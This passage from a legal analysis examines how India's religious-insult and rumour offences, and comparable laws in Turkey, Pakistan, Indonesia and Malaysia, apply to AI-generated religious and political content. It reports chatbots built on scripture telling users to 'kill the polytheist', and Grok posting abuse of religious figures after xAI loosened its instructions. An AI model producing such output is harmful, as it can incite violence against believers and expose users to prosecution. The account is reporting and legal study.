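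Chatbots based on scripture raised a different problem because some of their answers condoned violence. In February 2023 Sukuru Sai Vineet, a 23-year-old Google employee in Bengaluru, launched GitaGPT as a weekend project. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3 and answered questions from the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which Krishna counsels a warrior on a battlefield. At least four similar chatbots soon followed. The Quint's *When Bhagavad Gita Goes GPT, What Happens to Priests?* tested the five with more than 120 prompts and found such answers. Vineet's chatbot described disbelievers as "doomed to destruction". Another product, Ask Quran, had advised users to "kill the polytheist".

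Vineet blamed the setting of the text, which opens with two sides of a family about to fight. Nirant Kasliwal, a machine learning consultant, agreed that a chatbot based on a scripture that condones violence will produce answers that do too. But he also told The Quint that when such a chatbot goes into unrelated subjects, its maker has usually been lazy, careless or short of time. Vineet's own chatbot greeted users with "What troubles you, my child?", but he called it "extremely dangerous" for other chatbots to pretend to be Krishna. He admitted that he had not consulted any scholars.

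Section 299 fits these answers poorly because a devotee's chatbot that paraphrases scripture hardly insults the religion that scripture belongs to. The enmity offence is more plausible if a chatbot tells followers of one faith that followers of another deserve to die. But courts require intention for that offence, and Kasliwal was describing carelessness. The Quint mentions no police case against any of the makers. It also doesn't give the share of answers that condoned violence, so its test shows only that the chatbots could give such answers.

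The dispute over Google's Gemini in February 2024 was about politics more than religion. A user on X posted a chat in which Gemini explained why some experts called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. The answer cited the Hindu nationalist ideology of Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied on X that the answer violated rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and "several provisions of the Criminal code".

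Chandrasekhar did not identify the provisions, and it is hard to see which he meant. A summary of what experts think of a government does not insult a religion, and an allegation that a party mistreats minorities is not obviously an attempt to set communities against each other. He accused Google and did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The ministry followed up with its advisory of 1 March 2024.

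In March 2025, Grok was replying to people on X in Hindi slang, some of it abusive. Greater Kashmir's *India may take criminal action against ‘Provocative’ Queries* (2025) relayed a Times of India report in which unnamed official sources warned that both the user and the platform could face criminal action over questions that provoked inflammatory replies.

This is weak evidence of government policy because it is one newspaper's account of another's unnamed sources, and it cites no section of any law and no actual case. It is still of some interest because it describes the prompt itself as a possible crime, and no Indian court has settled whether it can be one. When the ministry took formal action over Grok in January 2026, it wrote to X about sexual images.

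### Images of gods, gurus and temples

Police have used section 299 most directly against a fake video of the Golden Temple in Amritsar, the holiest shrine of Sikhism. The video, which spread widely on social media, appeared to show the temple collapsing in floodwater. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC), which manages Sikh shrines, complained to the Amritsar police, who registered an FIR against unknown persons. Within days, the Maharashtra police registered another after a Mumbai resident complained, according to The Tribune's *AI-morphed Golden Temple video*. A Sikh representative said the police had promised to find and arrest whoever had generated and uploaded the video.

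The Maharashtra FIR combined section 299 with section 67 of the IT Act, which punishes obscene material. The video shows a collapsing building, which is not obscene on any ordinary reading. Section 299 is more plausible, but it would require proof that the maker intended to outrage Sikhs, and many people post fake disasters simply to attract views. The most obvious wrong is the falsehood, but that alone is not enough for section 353. The amended IT Rules now cover this kind of video more directly, through a duty to prevent deceptive depictions of events.

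Other complaints concerned images that may well have been devotional. On 19 January 2026 the administration of the Jagannath temple in Puri complained to police about a social media account that had posted AI images and videos of Lord Jagannath. One video showed a crane pouring milk over him in front of the temple. A researcher on Jagannath culture objected that this had no basis in the temple's tradition, according to Devdiscourse's *AI videos of Lord Jagannath surface, police complaint filed* (2026).

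Hindus commonly bathe images of their gods in milk as an act of worship, so the crane looks more like bad taste than malice. The temple may also have doubted that section 299 clearly covered such activities, since its managing committee had recently decided to seek an amendment that would make them punishable.

In May 2025 the YouTuber Dhruv Rathee, who had more than 28 million followers, published a 25-minute AI-animated film about the Sikh guru Gobind Singh and the warrior Banda Singh Bahadur. The Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee (SGPC) forbids actors or animators to portray the gurus. Sikh organisations and politicians demanded the film's removal and criminal action, and a Sikh body in Delhi sent the police a complaint. Rathee withdrew the film, saying he had meant to tell the stories of Indian heroes in an educational format, as ThePrint's *YouTuber Dhruv Rathee takes down video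 after backlash* reports.

The SGPC's ban is a religious rule that does not bind courts, and it has varied over time. In 2014 the committee allowed an animated film about the guru's four sons, and in 2016 it let government vans screen the film across Punjab. A court would probably have found no malice in Rathee's film, but he took it down before a court could rule, which shows that complaints can lead people to withdraw lawful speech without an official order.

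A complaint in Mumbai in March 2026 concerned a poster for the film *Dhurandhar: The Revenge* that showed the actor Ranveer Singh in Sikh dress holding a cigarette. The poster offended Sikhs because their code of conduct forbids tobacco. OECD's *AI-Generated Film Poster Sparks Outrage Among Sikh Community in Mumbai*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the poster to AI and mentions formal investigations. The entry is a machine-written summary and does not identify who made the poster. The complaints also covered scenes in the film, so AI was only part of the grievance, perhaps a small one.

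### The Manikarnika Ghat cases

The largest group of FIRs came from Varanasi, where the authorities were redeveloping Manikarnika Ghat, one of the most sacred Hindu cremation sites. On the night of 16 January 2026, posts on X accused them of damaging religious structures there. Police registered eight FIRs against several accounts and eight people, including two opposition members of parliament, Sanjay Singh and Pappu Yadav.

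The Quint's *FIR Against Sanjay Singh, Pappu Yadav for 'Misleading' Manikarnika Ghat Content* reports that the complaints came from the construction company and a government official. Both had an interest in defending the project, though their complaints could still be correct. Police alleged that the posts used AI-generated images linked to Hindu deities, misled devotees and hurt their feelings. Police also objected to posts that compared the government with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, whom many Hindus remember for destroying temples.

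A deputy commissioner said that the police were taking action against users who had reposted the images or commented on them, as well as those who first posted them. He told reporters that the posts had been an attempt to create "an anti-government mindset in society", but creating such a mindset is not an element of any of the speech offences. A politician who accuses the government of harming a Hindu site is, at least on the surface, defending the site, so malice towards Hindus is an unlikely motive. The rumour offence fits better if the images were false and likely to create enmity between communities, but their main target was the government.

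It is also unclear how false the posts were. The local administration said that the visuals were digitally manipulated and bore no resemblance to the redevelopment work, according to The Logical Indian's *AI-Generated Images on Manikarnika Ghat Redevelopment Trigger 8 FIRs*. The district magistrate denied that any temple had been damaged. But officials also promised to preserve and reinstall damaged idols and artwork, so the work had evidently disturbed something. The Uttar Pradesh president of the opposition Congress party challenged them to put the idols on public display. The fact that some of the images were synthetic does not establish how false the posts were, because an AI image can exaggerate real damage and a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim.

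Singh argued that raising concerns about heritage should not count as misinformation. The press reports do not give the legal sections cited in the FIRs or the result of any forensic test, and they differ on which party Yadav belongs to. The Quint used AI tools to produce its article from other newspapers' reports, so its details warrant some caution.

### The clashes in Ujjain

The Ujjain case is the most serious in the record because it involved violence. The city, in Madhya Pradesh, planned to remove part of the Shahi Masjid, an old mosque, to widen a road before a Hindu pilgrimage festival in 2028. On the morning of 28 September 2026, crowds threw stones at police, who responded with tear gas and a baton charge. Six officers were injured. In a Hindi headline, the newspaper Jagran (2026) blamed AI pictures and videos for spoiling the atmosphere in the city.

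The posts the report then describes are mostly ordinary appeals that people made from their own accounts. One man asked people on Instagram to gather at a square near the mosque. Another allegedly called on people to meet at the mosque at two in the morning. According to police, some messages claimed that officials would demolish the whole building, and some compared the plan with the destruction of the Babri Masjid, the mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu crowd tore down in 1992.

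Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026), another Hindi report, also describes a video in which a man said police had arrived with an excavator and told everyone to come quickly. According to police cited in the report, two other accounts had posted fabricated AI content. Neither report explains what the AI content showed, which tool produced it or how police recognised it.

The High Court had cleared the partial demolition 19 days before that morning, and protests had gone on since the Saturday, according to The New Indian Express' *Ujjain on edge after stone-pelting on cops over mosque removal drive* (2026). Overnight, the mosque committee agreed to remove the section itself, the protesters went home, and the administration reportedly withdrew the earthmovers. The man who warned of an excavator may therefore have been passing on news that was a few hours out of date. The posts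 probably helped bring the crowd back, but there is no good evidence that synthetic images did, and many people in Ujjain already had a reason to be angry.

Reports of the police action vary because the number of cases grew quickly. On the day of the clashes, Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026) reported that police had registered a case against seven people and detained 15. Mehta (2026), in *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive*, counted ten accused, five of them social media influencers. By the next evening, Nai Dunia reported eight cases against more than 30 people for stone-throwing and related offences, and further action against four young men over online content. Amar Ujala's *उज्जैन* (2026) reported that 15 people had been arrested, including the five influencers.

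Police cited sections 196(1), 299 and 353(2) of the BNS for the online content, along with section 3(5) on common intention. Section 299 is the least convincing, because neither a call to defend a mosque nor an accusation against the city's administration insults Islam or Hinduism. Section 353(2), the rumour offence, fits the false claim about the whole mosque much better, but it requires at least two communities, and the posts mainly accused officials. The comparison with Ayodhya could meet that requirement, because it encourages Muslims to see the roadworks as an attack by Hindus.

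Nai Dunia's *शाही मस्जिद* (2026) reports that by 1 October police had also had more than 100 Instagram and Facebook accounts and pages blocked, many times the number of people accused over online content. The owner of a blocked account loses the use of it without any court having considered whether the posts broke the law.

### What judges have decided

No High Court appears to have ruled on whether an AI-made image or video satisfies section 299. The nearest case concerns a 23-minute video that the YouTuber Sameer MD published in July 2025 about the temple town of Dharmasthala in Karnataka. The video used AI-generated pictures to illustrate a former sanitation worker's allegation that the temple administration had forced him to bury the bodies of women who had been sexually assaulted.

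Police registered an FIR on 12 July for provoking a riot, giving false information about an offence and making statements that cause public mischief. ETV Bharat's *Dharmasthala Mass Burial* reports that the district police chief said the video was AI-generated and contained details missing from the official complaint and witness statements. Deccan Chronicle's *YouTuber Sameer gets anticipatory bail* reports that a district court granted Sameer anticipatory bail (bail granted before any arrest) in August, on condition that he not repeat the alleged offence.

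Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court, who had ruled against X over Sahyog, paused the investigation on 1 April 2026. Bar and Bench's *Karnataka HC stays case against YouTuber Sameer MD over video on Dharmasthala* reports that the pause was to last until the next hearing, on 22 April. The interim order did not clear Sameer MD.

Sameer's lawyer said that the video relied on material already in the public domain. The state replied that the pictures of alleged victims went beyond the complaint and the testimony, according to The News Minute's *Karnataka HC stays probe against YouTuber Sameer MD over Dharmasthala video*. The state's point has some merit, because a narrator can attribute an allegation to a witness, but a realistic picture of a body includes no such qualification, and some viewers will take it as proof. A clear label would address much of this concern. The court orally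 advised Sameer's lawyer to warn him against posting more about the pending case, but did not formally forbid new videos.

On 14 May another judge of the same court ruled for the other side and went further, directing the state government and police to remove deepfakes and AI-manipulated content about the temple's head, Veerendra Heggade, and his family from social media and news outlets (James, 2026, *Karnataka High Court Directs Takedown Of AI-Generated, Morphed Content Maligning Dharmasthala Pontiff*). The order protects identifiable people, and a deity could not easily obtain the same protection.

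Two cases with no known AI element suggest how courts might treat AI images under the insult offence. In one, Justice Nagaprasanna refused on 30 January 2026 to stop a case over obscene pictures of Hindu deities in a WhatsApp group with nearly 250 members. According to Bhandarkar in *Karnataka HC refuses to quash FIR over offensive images of Hindu deities*, he thought the pictures tended on their face to outrage believers, and he left the question of the accused man's intention to the trial. Police had arrested the man in February 2021 and had still not finished investigating almost five years later.

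By contrast, the Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed an FIR in September 2026 over a song in the film *Yaarian 2*. The song showed an actor who was not a baptised Sikh wearing a kirpan, the dagger that baptised Sikhs carry. Chishti (2026), in *'Yaarian 2' Song Depicting Non-Amritdhari Actor Wearing Kirpan Not Insult*, reports the court's reasoning that an inadvertent artistic portrayal does not show malice. The Puri crane video and Rathee's animation are much closer to this song than to the WhatsApp pictures. An AI image as obscene as those pictures would probably go to trial.

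A Delhi court also granted bail to a man who had reposted an AI image of Prime Minister Modi with the film star Shah Rukh Khan. Bar and Bench's *Delhi court grants bail to man booked for AI morphed picture* explains that the evidence was mainly electronic and police already had his phone. The same reasoning would apply to most cases about AI images, because a suspect can do little to alter a post that police have already copied.

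In Himachal Pradesh, the High Court gave bail to a man accused of sharing an AI image of Modi with a slogan praising Pakistan. He said that his son had created the account and that the person who reported him had access to his phone, according to Lokmat Times' *Himachal HC grants bail to man accused of posting AI-generated PM image*. An account name does not prove who posted the image. Neither bail order decided whether the image was criminal.

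### The cases against Meta's India head

Police came closest to acting against an AI company in two Hyderabad cases against Meta's India head, Arun Srinivas. The cases concerned images and videos of Modi and had nothing to do with religion. One complainant listed about 20 Instagram reels and Facebook posts. The other objected to AI-generated and altered images that showed Modi with people such as Donald Trump in ways he called obscene and misleading. *Meta India head named in FIR over posts targeting PM* (Singh, 2026) reports that the two FIRs of 29 July cited identity theft and obscenity under the IT Act, and forgery and the rumour offence under the BNS.

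Although Meta develops AI models, the complaints accused it of letting users post the material, and Singh's report does not suggest that Meta's software made it. Police therefore named Srinivas as the head of a platform. The charge under section 353(2) looks weak because mocking a politician does not by itself set two communities against each other, and an executive's job title does not prove intent under the BNS.

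The FIRs came when Meta was in trouble for removing both too much content and too little. *PM Modi AI Deepfake Row* (Nair, 2026) reports that a few days earlier, the Hyderabad police had summoned the company to explain how it detected AI-generated scams and other manipulated content. In the same period, Facebook had briefly restricted a genuine video by Modi, apologised and restored it, and the IT ministry had summoned Meta's global head of public policy.

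By the Thursday evening after the FIRs, all the reported links were inactive. Police described the investigation as preliminary and said they had reached no conclusions. The episode shows how an FIR can put pressure on a company before anyone has tested the charge. Srinivas had personal reasons to want the posts removed, even if no court would convict him over them.

### Who gets named

The table lists the main disputes over images and video. The "AI" labels in the first column all come from complainants, police or the press.

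| AI material | People or accounts blamed | Sections in the FIR | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the Golden Temple collapsing | Unknown persons | BNS 299 and IT Act 67 in Maharashtra | Police looking for the makers and uploaders |
| Videos of Lord Jagannath | One social media account | None, because the report covers only a complaint | Complaint to police |
| Images of Manikarnika Ghat | Eight people, including two members of parliament, and several X accounts | BNS sections not reported | Investigation |
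| Film poster with a cigarette | Not reported | Not reported | Investigation |
| Posts about the Ujjain mosque | Four young men | BNS 196(1), 299, 353(2) and 3(5) | Arrests and more than 100 blocked accounts |
| Video about Dharmasthala | One YouTuber | BNS 192, 240 and 353(1)(b) | High Court paused the investigation |
| Images of Modi in Hyderabad | Unknown account holders and Meta's India head | IT Act 66C and 67; BNS 353(2) and 336(4) | Preliminary investigation |

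No report says that any of these FIRs names the developer of the model or the company that offered the image generator. Police either named people who had posted the material or opened a case against unknown persons. The person who posted the material is easier to trace, because a complainant can copy the address of a post and the platform can usually help police find the account holder. None of the reports identifies the tool, so investigators may not have known which company to approach. The metadata that the IT Rules now require could help them identify it, but only if the metadata survives copying, and a person running an open-weight model can leave it out.

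Indian police may have accused a developer in a small-town case that the national media did not cover. They may also find it easier to question a local influencer than a company in California, so the pattern does not show that they accept the legal arguments in the companies' favour.

The press reports are a poor sample for other reasons too. Newspapers are more likely to cover famous temples, politicians and riots than a quarrel over a picture in a village WhatsApp group. The complaints that made the news often came from organisations influential enough to get a hearing, such as the SGPC, the Puri temple and the contractor in Varanasi. None of the FIRs in the table is over an image that demeans Muslims, although researchers have found many such images online. The reports cannot show whether victims did not complain, police turned them away, or reporters missed the cases.

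The label "AI-generated" deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Police in Varanasi and Ujjain applied it while defending decisions by the authorities, and it gave them an easy reason to dismiss what the posts alleged. A defendant might be able to rebut it by producing the original photograph, with its date and location. If the image is synthetic, police would still have to show that the person who posted it knew that, and it is far from certain that someone who only reposted it did.

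## Turkey, Pakistan and other countries that punish religious insult

In July 2025, a Turkish court blocked about 50 posts by Grok because they insulted a religion. It could act within hours because it did not have to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. No Indian court has ordered the removal of a chatbot's own output on that ground, and Indian police have mostly pursued people who posted AI material.

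### Grok's posts in July 2025

xAI changed Grok's standing instructions on 6 July. The new text reportedly allowed politically incorrect statements if Grok supported them with arguments, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Users in Turkey soon found that the chatbot would now swear, and Bianet reports that they began asking it for profanity about political leaders and social media personalities. Grok replied publicly from its own account on X.

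Grok's abuse was at its worst on Tuesday 8 July, according to an Anadolu Agency report in Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye launches investigation into offensive posts by Grok AI* (2025). It targeted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, among others. The press also mentioned insults to "religious values", and the Ankara chief prosecutor named the Prophet Muhammad as a target in a statement.

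The prosecutor opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint and asked a court for restrictions under the internet law. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban* (2025) reports that the prosecutor cited a threat to public order and the court approved the request early on Wednesday 9 July. The order then went to the telecoms regulator, BTK, for enforcement. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* identifies the court as Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace. Such courts have a single judge, who rules on arrests, searches and blocking requests but does not hold trials.

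Sources disagree about what the court blocked. The prosecutor's statement referred to an access ban, and Bianet reported that day that the ban covered all of Grok. Anadolu mentioned "accounts and posts". Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* described a block on "some content" and quoted the transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, as saying Turkey had not yet imposed a total ban.

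The best evidence comes from *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, published by the Freedom of Expression Association (İFÖD), a Turkish group that collects blocking decisions. It lists the decision as number 2025/8170, covering 50 posts. X deleted some of them and hid the rest from users in Turkey. Bianet has since reported a separate July order against Grok itself that nobody carried out, but gives no number for it. Either way, Grok stayed available in Turkey and only individual posts disappeared.

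İFÖD says the authorities assessed the 50 posts as insults to the president and as denigration of religious values, but it does not say how many fell under each category. The outcome might have been different if Grok had insulted only the Prophet or only Erdoğan.

### The Turkish offences

Three provisions fit the targets that the prosecutor named.

- Article 216(3) of the penal code punishes anyone who publicly denigrates the religious values of a section of the population, if the act is capable of disturbing public peace. The penalty is six months to one year in prison, and article 218 allows up to half as much again when the offender uses the media.
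- Article 299 punishes insulting the president with one to four years. A prosecution needs the justice minister's permission.
- Law 5816 of 1951 punishes insults to Atatürk's memory with one to three years.

News reports said the alleged insults carried up to four years in prison, which is the maximum for insulting the president. The religious offence carries the lightest penalty of the three and, unlike section 299 of India's BNS, requires a risk to public peace.

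Turkish law has a less demanding mental element than Indian law. It requires intention but not malice, and its general definition of intention includes a weaker form, in which a person foresees that the offence may result and goes ahead anyway. A prosecutor could argue that an xAI manager foresaw that loosening Grok's instructions might lead it to insult religion, and loosened them anyway. The prosecutor would still need evidence about a particular manager, because the Turkish code does not allow criminal penalties against companies.

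The Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* quotes Gönenç Gürkaynak, one of X's lawyers in Turkey, who said he could not have predicted that Grok would "face direct criminal prosecution". However, software cannot be a defendant in Turkey or India, and the reports name no human suspect.

The satirical magazine *LeMan* had faced the same allegation eight days before the Grok order. Prosecutors said one of its cartoons denigrated religious values, and an Istanbul court blocked the magazine's content on 1 July. The magazine denied that the cartoon showed the Prophet. Police detained the cartoonist and three colleagues. Grok's output had no human author to detain, so the state could only block content, at least at first.

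### Blocking without proof of intent

Under article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, Law No. 5651, a judge may order the removal or blocking of online content to protect life, property, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. In urgent cases, the presidency or a ministry can ask the head of BTK to act before a judge rules. BTK must then submit its decision to a judge within 24 hours, and the judge has another 48 hours to rule. Platforms and network operators have four hours to comply.

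None of these steps requires a finding about anyone's state of mind, so the questions about malice that make an Indian prosecution so difficult do not arise. There is no accused person, and the judge considers the content and the danger it poses. *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* (Yurtsever, 2025), written by a Turkish lawyer, concludes that the authorities now treat AI outputs as publishable content, even though no editor chose the words. It adds that blocking works particularly well against foreign AI companies, because the state does not have to find a developer in Turkey or collect a fine abroad.

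There is a case for allowing orders against web addresses without proof of intent. A false video that might start a riot is dangerous whether or not its maker meant harm, and such an order does not put anyone in prison. But speakers lose the protection of an intent requirement, so these orders need some other limit.

Since its judgment in a case brought by the newspaper *BirGün*, Turkey's Constitutional Court has held that article 8/A covers only content that is unlawful on its face and clearly threatens public order. İFÖD found that judges had not applied this test in any of the 1,388 decisions it identified from 2020 to 2025. İFÖD campaigns against blocking and can count only the decisions it finds, but it gives the number and date of most of the decisions it discusses. It also credits the few judges who reasoned properly, including one who lifted a block on the whole of Armut.com, a services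 marketplace, because blocking a single page would have been enough.

The July order listed individual posts, which was fairly narrow compared with Turkey's use of the same article to block all of Wikipedia in April 2017. That block lasted more than two and a half years, so Uraloğlu's threat to ban Grok entirely was credible. He argued that AI is software that acts within the limits people give it, so it was "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request". This puts the responsibility on whoever sets the limits, although users made the requests. The press reports mention no action against those users.

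Blocking 50 posts could not stop Grok from writing more. xAI said on the same day that it had taken steps to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which probably had more effect. But the company was then facing criticism in several countries because Grok had also praised Hitler, so the change can't be attributed to Turkey alone.

### Later orders and the state of the investigation

In September 2025 a court ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, again on grounds of national security and public order. *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) dates the first report of the order to 11 September. Nobody has identified the court. According to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*, the order would have stopped users from summoning Grok by mentioning it in a post, but the chatbot built into X would have kept working.

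X did not apply the order, and the account stayed visible in Turkey. İFÖD reports that X also left Ask Perplexity, another AI service's account, visible despite a court order to block it. Earlier that year, X had complied quickly with orders against hundreds of Turkish opposition accounts. No source explains why it did not apply the order against its own chatbot.

A third order, issued by an Istanbul judge in December 2025, did not concern religion. It blocked 177 news reports and posts about alleged stock market manipulation involving a deputy minister and his wife. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* reports that the order also covered content by Grok. To protect a politician's reputation, the judge used the same article of law that a court had applied in July to vulgar abuse of the Prophet.

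İFÖD attributes this partly to a change in the law. The Constitutional Court had annulled article 9, which people used to block material that violated their personal rights, so applicants turned to article 8/A. İFÖD counted 71 decisions under article 8/A in 2024 and 179 in 2025, while the number of blocked addresses rose from 828 to more than 6,300. The mass arrests that began with the detention of Istanbul's mayor in March 2025 account for much of the rise. In a separate sample of 1,306 items about news, journalists and civil society, MLSA's *FreeWebTurkey 2024-2025 İnternet Sansürü Raporu* (2025) found that article 8/A was the most common ground, at 38%. Religious insult accounts for a very small share of these restrictions.

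The criminal investigation has produced no reported indictment. Anadolu Agency's *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of the state news agency's earlier stories dated 19 August 2026, more than a year after the affair, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome. Prosecutors may have left the file open or closed it without an announcement, but they have not publicly tested whether anyone can be criminally liable for what Grok wrote.

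A bill that reached Turkey's parliament on 7 November 2025 would set out who is liable when someone uses an AI system to commit the offence of insult. *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Gide, explains that the user who directs the system to commit the offence would be the principal offender. Content providers and developers would share responsibility for blocking harmful AI content within six hours. According to a translation on Mondaq, developers whose design or training enables such an offence would face a penalty increased by half.

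The clause on users would mostly confirm what a court could already decide. The clause on developers is far harsher, because almost any general-purpose model can write an insult. On a literal reading, the model's design "enables" the offence, and the developer would face a heavier sentence than the person who asked for the insult. Neither summary mentions a requirement that the developer intended the result, but a court might infer one, since Turkish criminal law generally requires intention.

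The bill, which would have required labels on deepfakes, does not appear to have passed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content* reported in November 2026 that the Justice Ministry was still considering such labels for its next package of reforms.

### Pakistan's blasphemy and cybercrime laws

Pakistan inherited the same colonial offence of religious insult as India, but later governments raised its penalty and added offences with much harsher ones. The Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, 2016 (PECA), the cybercrime law, created a hatred offence for online material.

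| Provision | Act | State of mind in the text | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penal code, 295-A | Insulting the religion or beliefs of a class of citizens | Deliberate and malicious intention of outraging religious feelings | 10 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Penal code, 295-B | Defiling or damaging a Quran or an extract from it, or using it in a derogatory way | "Wilfully" | Life in prison |
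| Penal code, 295-C | Defiling the name of the Prophet Muhammad, directly or indirectly, by words, images or innuendo | None | Death |
| PECA, 11 | Preparing or disseminating information that advances interfaith, sectarian or racial hatred, or is likely to | None | 7 years in prison, a fine, or both |

Section 295-C originally allowed life imprisonment as an alternative to death. The Federal Shariat Court, which reviews laws for conformity with Islam, ruled in 1990 that only death was permissible. Pakistan has not executed anyone for blasphemy, but convicts have spent years on death row, and crowds have killed dozens of people after accusations.

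As worded, these offences cover much more of what happens in a private chat than section 299 of the BNS does. Section 295-C does not mention an audience, and it covers innuendo and indirect insult. Section 11 of PECA punishes preparing hateful material as well as spreading it. Suppose a student in Lahore asks an image generator for a picture of the Prophet and saves the result. Many Muslims regard any such picture as an insult, and the prompt and the saved file would both be evidence. The student could say that he was curious or did not expect the picture he got. In India, that would probably end the case because it would show he had no malice. In Pakistan, he would first have to persuade a court that section 295-C requires intent, which its text does not mention, and he would probably be in prison while he did so.

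Section 295-B is harder to apply to AI because a generated video of a burning Quran damages no physical copy. A prosecutor would have to argue that the output uses an extract from the Quran in a derogatory way. That argument is more plausible if a video shows real verses or a chatbot has rewritten them as a joke.

Existing social media cases suggest that someone who forwards an AI output could be punished for blasphemy, as well as the person who generated it. In March 2024 a court in Punjab sentenced a 22-year-old student to death for preparing blasphemous pictures and videos, and a 17-year-old to life in prison for sharing them on WhatsApp. Their lawyers said the case was false. Nothing suggests that the pictures were AI-made, but the two roles match those of a person who prompts an image and a friend who passes it on.

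In 2024 the intelligence branch of the Punjab police and Pakistan's National Commission for Human Rights, a state body, both described a pattern of alleged entrapment in many online blasphemy cases. A stranger, often posing as a young woman, befriends a man online and adds him to a WhatsApp group where blasphemous material appears. She asks him what he has sent her, and when he forwards the material to find out what she means, she has a copy sent from his phone. Private groups take this evidence to the federal cybercrime investigators, who make the arrest. The commission counted 767 people in prison on blasphemy charges in mid-2024.

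The groups behind the complaints deny that they trap anyone, and the number of prisoners doesn't show how many were trapped. In July 2025 an Islamabad High Court judge thought the allegations serious enough to order the government to set up a commission of inquiry. Two other judges of the court suspended the order within days.

Generative AI would make this kind of trap easier to set. An accuser once had to find or draw an offensive picture, but can now generate one with the victim's name or face in it. Faking a screenshot of a chatbot conversation would be even easier. The victim's best evidence might be the deployer's log, but the company is usually abroad and may take months to answer a defence lawyer's request, by which time the accusation will have done most of its damage.

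Pakistan also allows blocking without a conviction. PECA as passed in 2016 let the telecoms regulator block content without going to court first, for reasons that included "the glory of Islam". In February 2023 the regulator blocked all of Wikipedia for about three days because the site had not removed material the regulator considered blasphemous. No comparable order against a chatbot is publicly known. A chatbot would be at greater risk of a full block than an encyclopedia, because it has no fixed page that its operator could delete.

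### Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia's new criminal code took effect on 2 January 2026 and replaced the blasphemy article, 156a, which had punished "abuse or desecration" of a religion with up to five years in prison. Article 300 now sets a maximum of three years for public acts of hostility, statements of hatred, and incitement to hostility, violence or discrimination. Article 301 raises the maximum to five years for anyone who spreads such material, including online, intending to make it public.

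The new wording protects religions as well as their followers, so although it resembles a hatred offence, a court could still use it to convict someone for hostility to a doctrine. Judges had already interpreted the older hatred clause in the law on electronic information broadly. In March 2025 a court in Medan sentenced a TikTok user, Ratu Thalisa, to two years and ten months in prison for telling a picture of Jesus on her phone to cut his hair. She was answering a viewer's comment, and the remark is hard to see as incitement against Christians. If the courts interpret article 300 in the same way, posting a chatbot's joke about a prophet could lead to a conviction.

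Indonesia's most instructive case about altered religious content predates generative AI. In 2016 a lecturer, Buni Yani, posted a short clip of a speech by Jakarta's Christian governor, Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, with a transcript that left out a word. The omission made the governor seem to say that the Quran deceived people. Huge protests followed, and in 2017 the governor went to prison for blasphemy. A court later sentenced Buni Yani to 18 months for tampering with the video. If a speech were entirely synthetic, the supposed speaker ought to be innocent, but he might have to prove that the clip is fake while facing protests.

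Malaysia has two overlapping laws. Section 298, the main provision in its penal code, punishes words, sounds, gestures or objects deliberately intended to wound another person's religious feelings, with up to one year in prison. Section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, as amended in 2025, carries up to two years in prison and a fine of 500,000 ringgit for sending certain kinds of content, including grossly offensive content, with intent to annoy, abuse, threaten or harass. It applies to a person who "makes, creates or solicits" the content and then sends it. "Solicits" describes prompting an AI system very well, although the legislature chose the word in 1998. The offence also requires sending the content, which a user who only reads the answer has probably not done.

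Malaysia's Sharia courts can also try Muslims for insulting Islam. The maximum prison sentence is two years in Kuala Lumpur and the other federal territories. These courts cannot try non-Muslims. They cannot try an AI company either, since the country's highest court held in 2025 that a company cannot profess a religion.

A company can, however, commit the penal code offence. In 2024 the convenience store chain KK Mart sold socks printed with the word "Allah". Prosecutors charged the company under section 298 and its supplier with abetment, and a court fined each of them 60,000 ringgit. Both companies pleaded guilty, so the court did not have to find that anyone at either company wanted to wound Muslims, and the case is little guide to how a contested trial would go. But it shows that a business may prefer a conviction for intentional insult to a long public dispute, even if probably nobody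 checked the stock. A deployer whose chatbot insulted Islam would face the same choice.

Neither Indonesia nor Malaysia appears to have a documented prosecution over AI-made religious content. Both temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026 over sexual images. The blocks show how quickly governments can act, since each cut off a whole AI service by administrative order, without a trial or a finding that xAI had acted with intent.

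### How the four compare with India

The table takes the offence in each country that best fits a chatbot's insult to a religious figure.

| Country | State of mind | Maximum prison term | Who can block, and how easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (BNS 299) | Deliberate and malicious intention | 3 years | Central government after a committee review, or many officers by notice |
| Turkey (216(3)) | Intention, possibly including a foreseen and accepted risk | 1 year, or 18 months through the media | A single judge, or the regulator with a judge's approval afterwards |
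| Pakistan (295-C) | None in the text | Death penalty | The regulator, without a court |
| Indonesia (300 and 301) | Intention | 3 years, or 5 for spreading the material | The communications ministry, without a court |
| Malaysia (298) | Deliberate intention to wound | 1 year | The regulator, through network operators |

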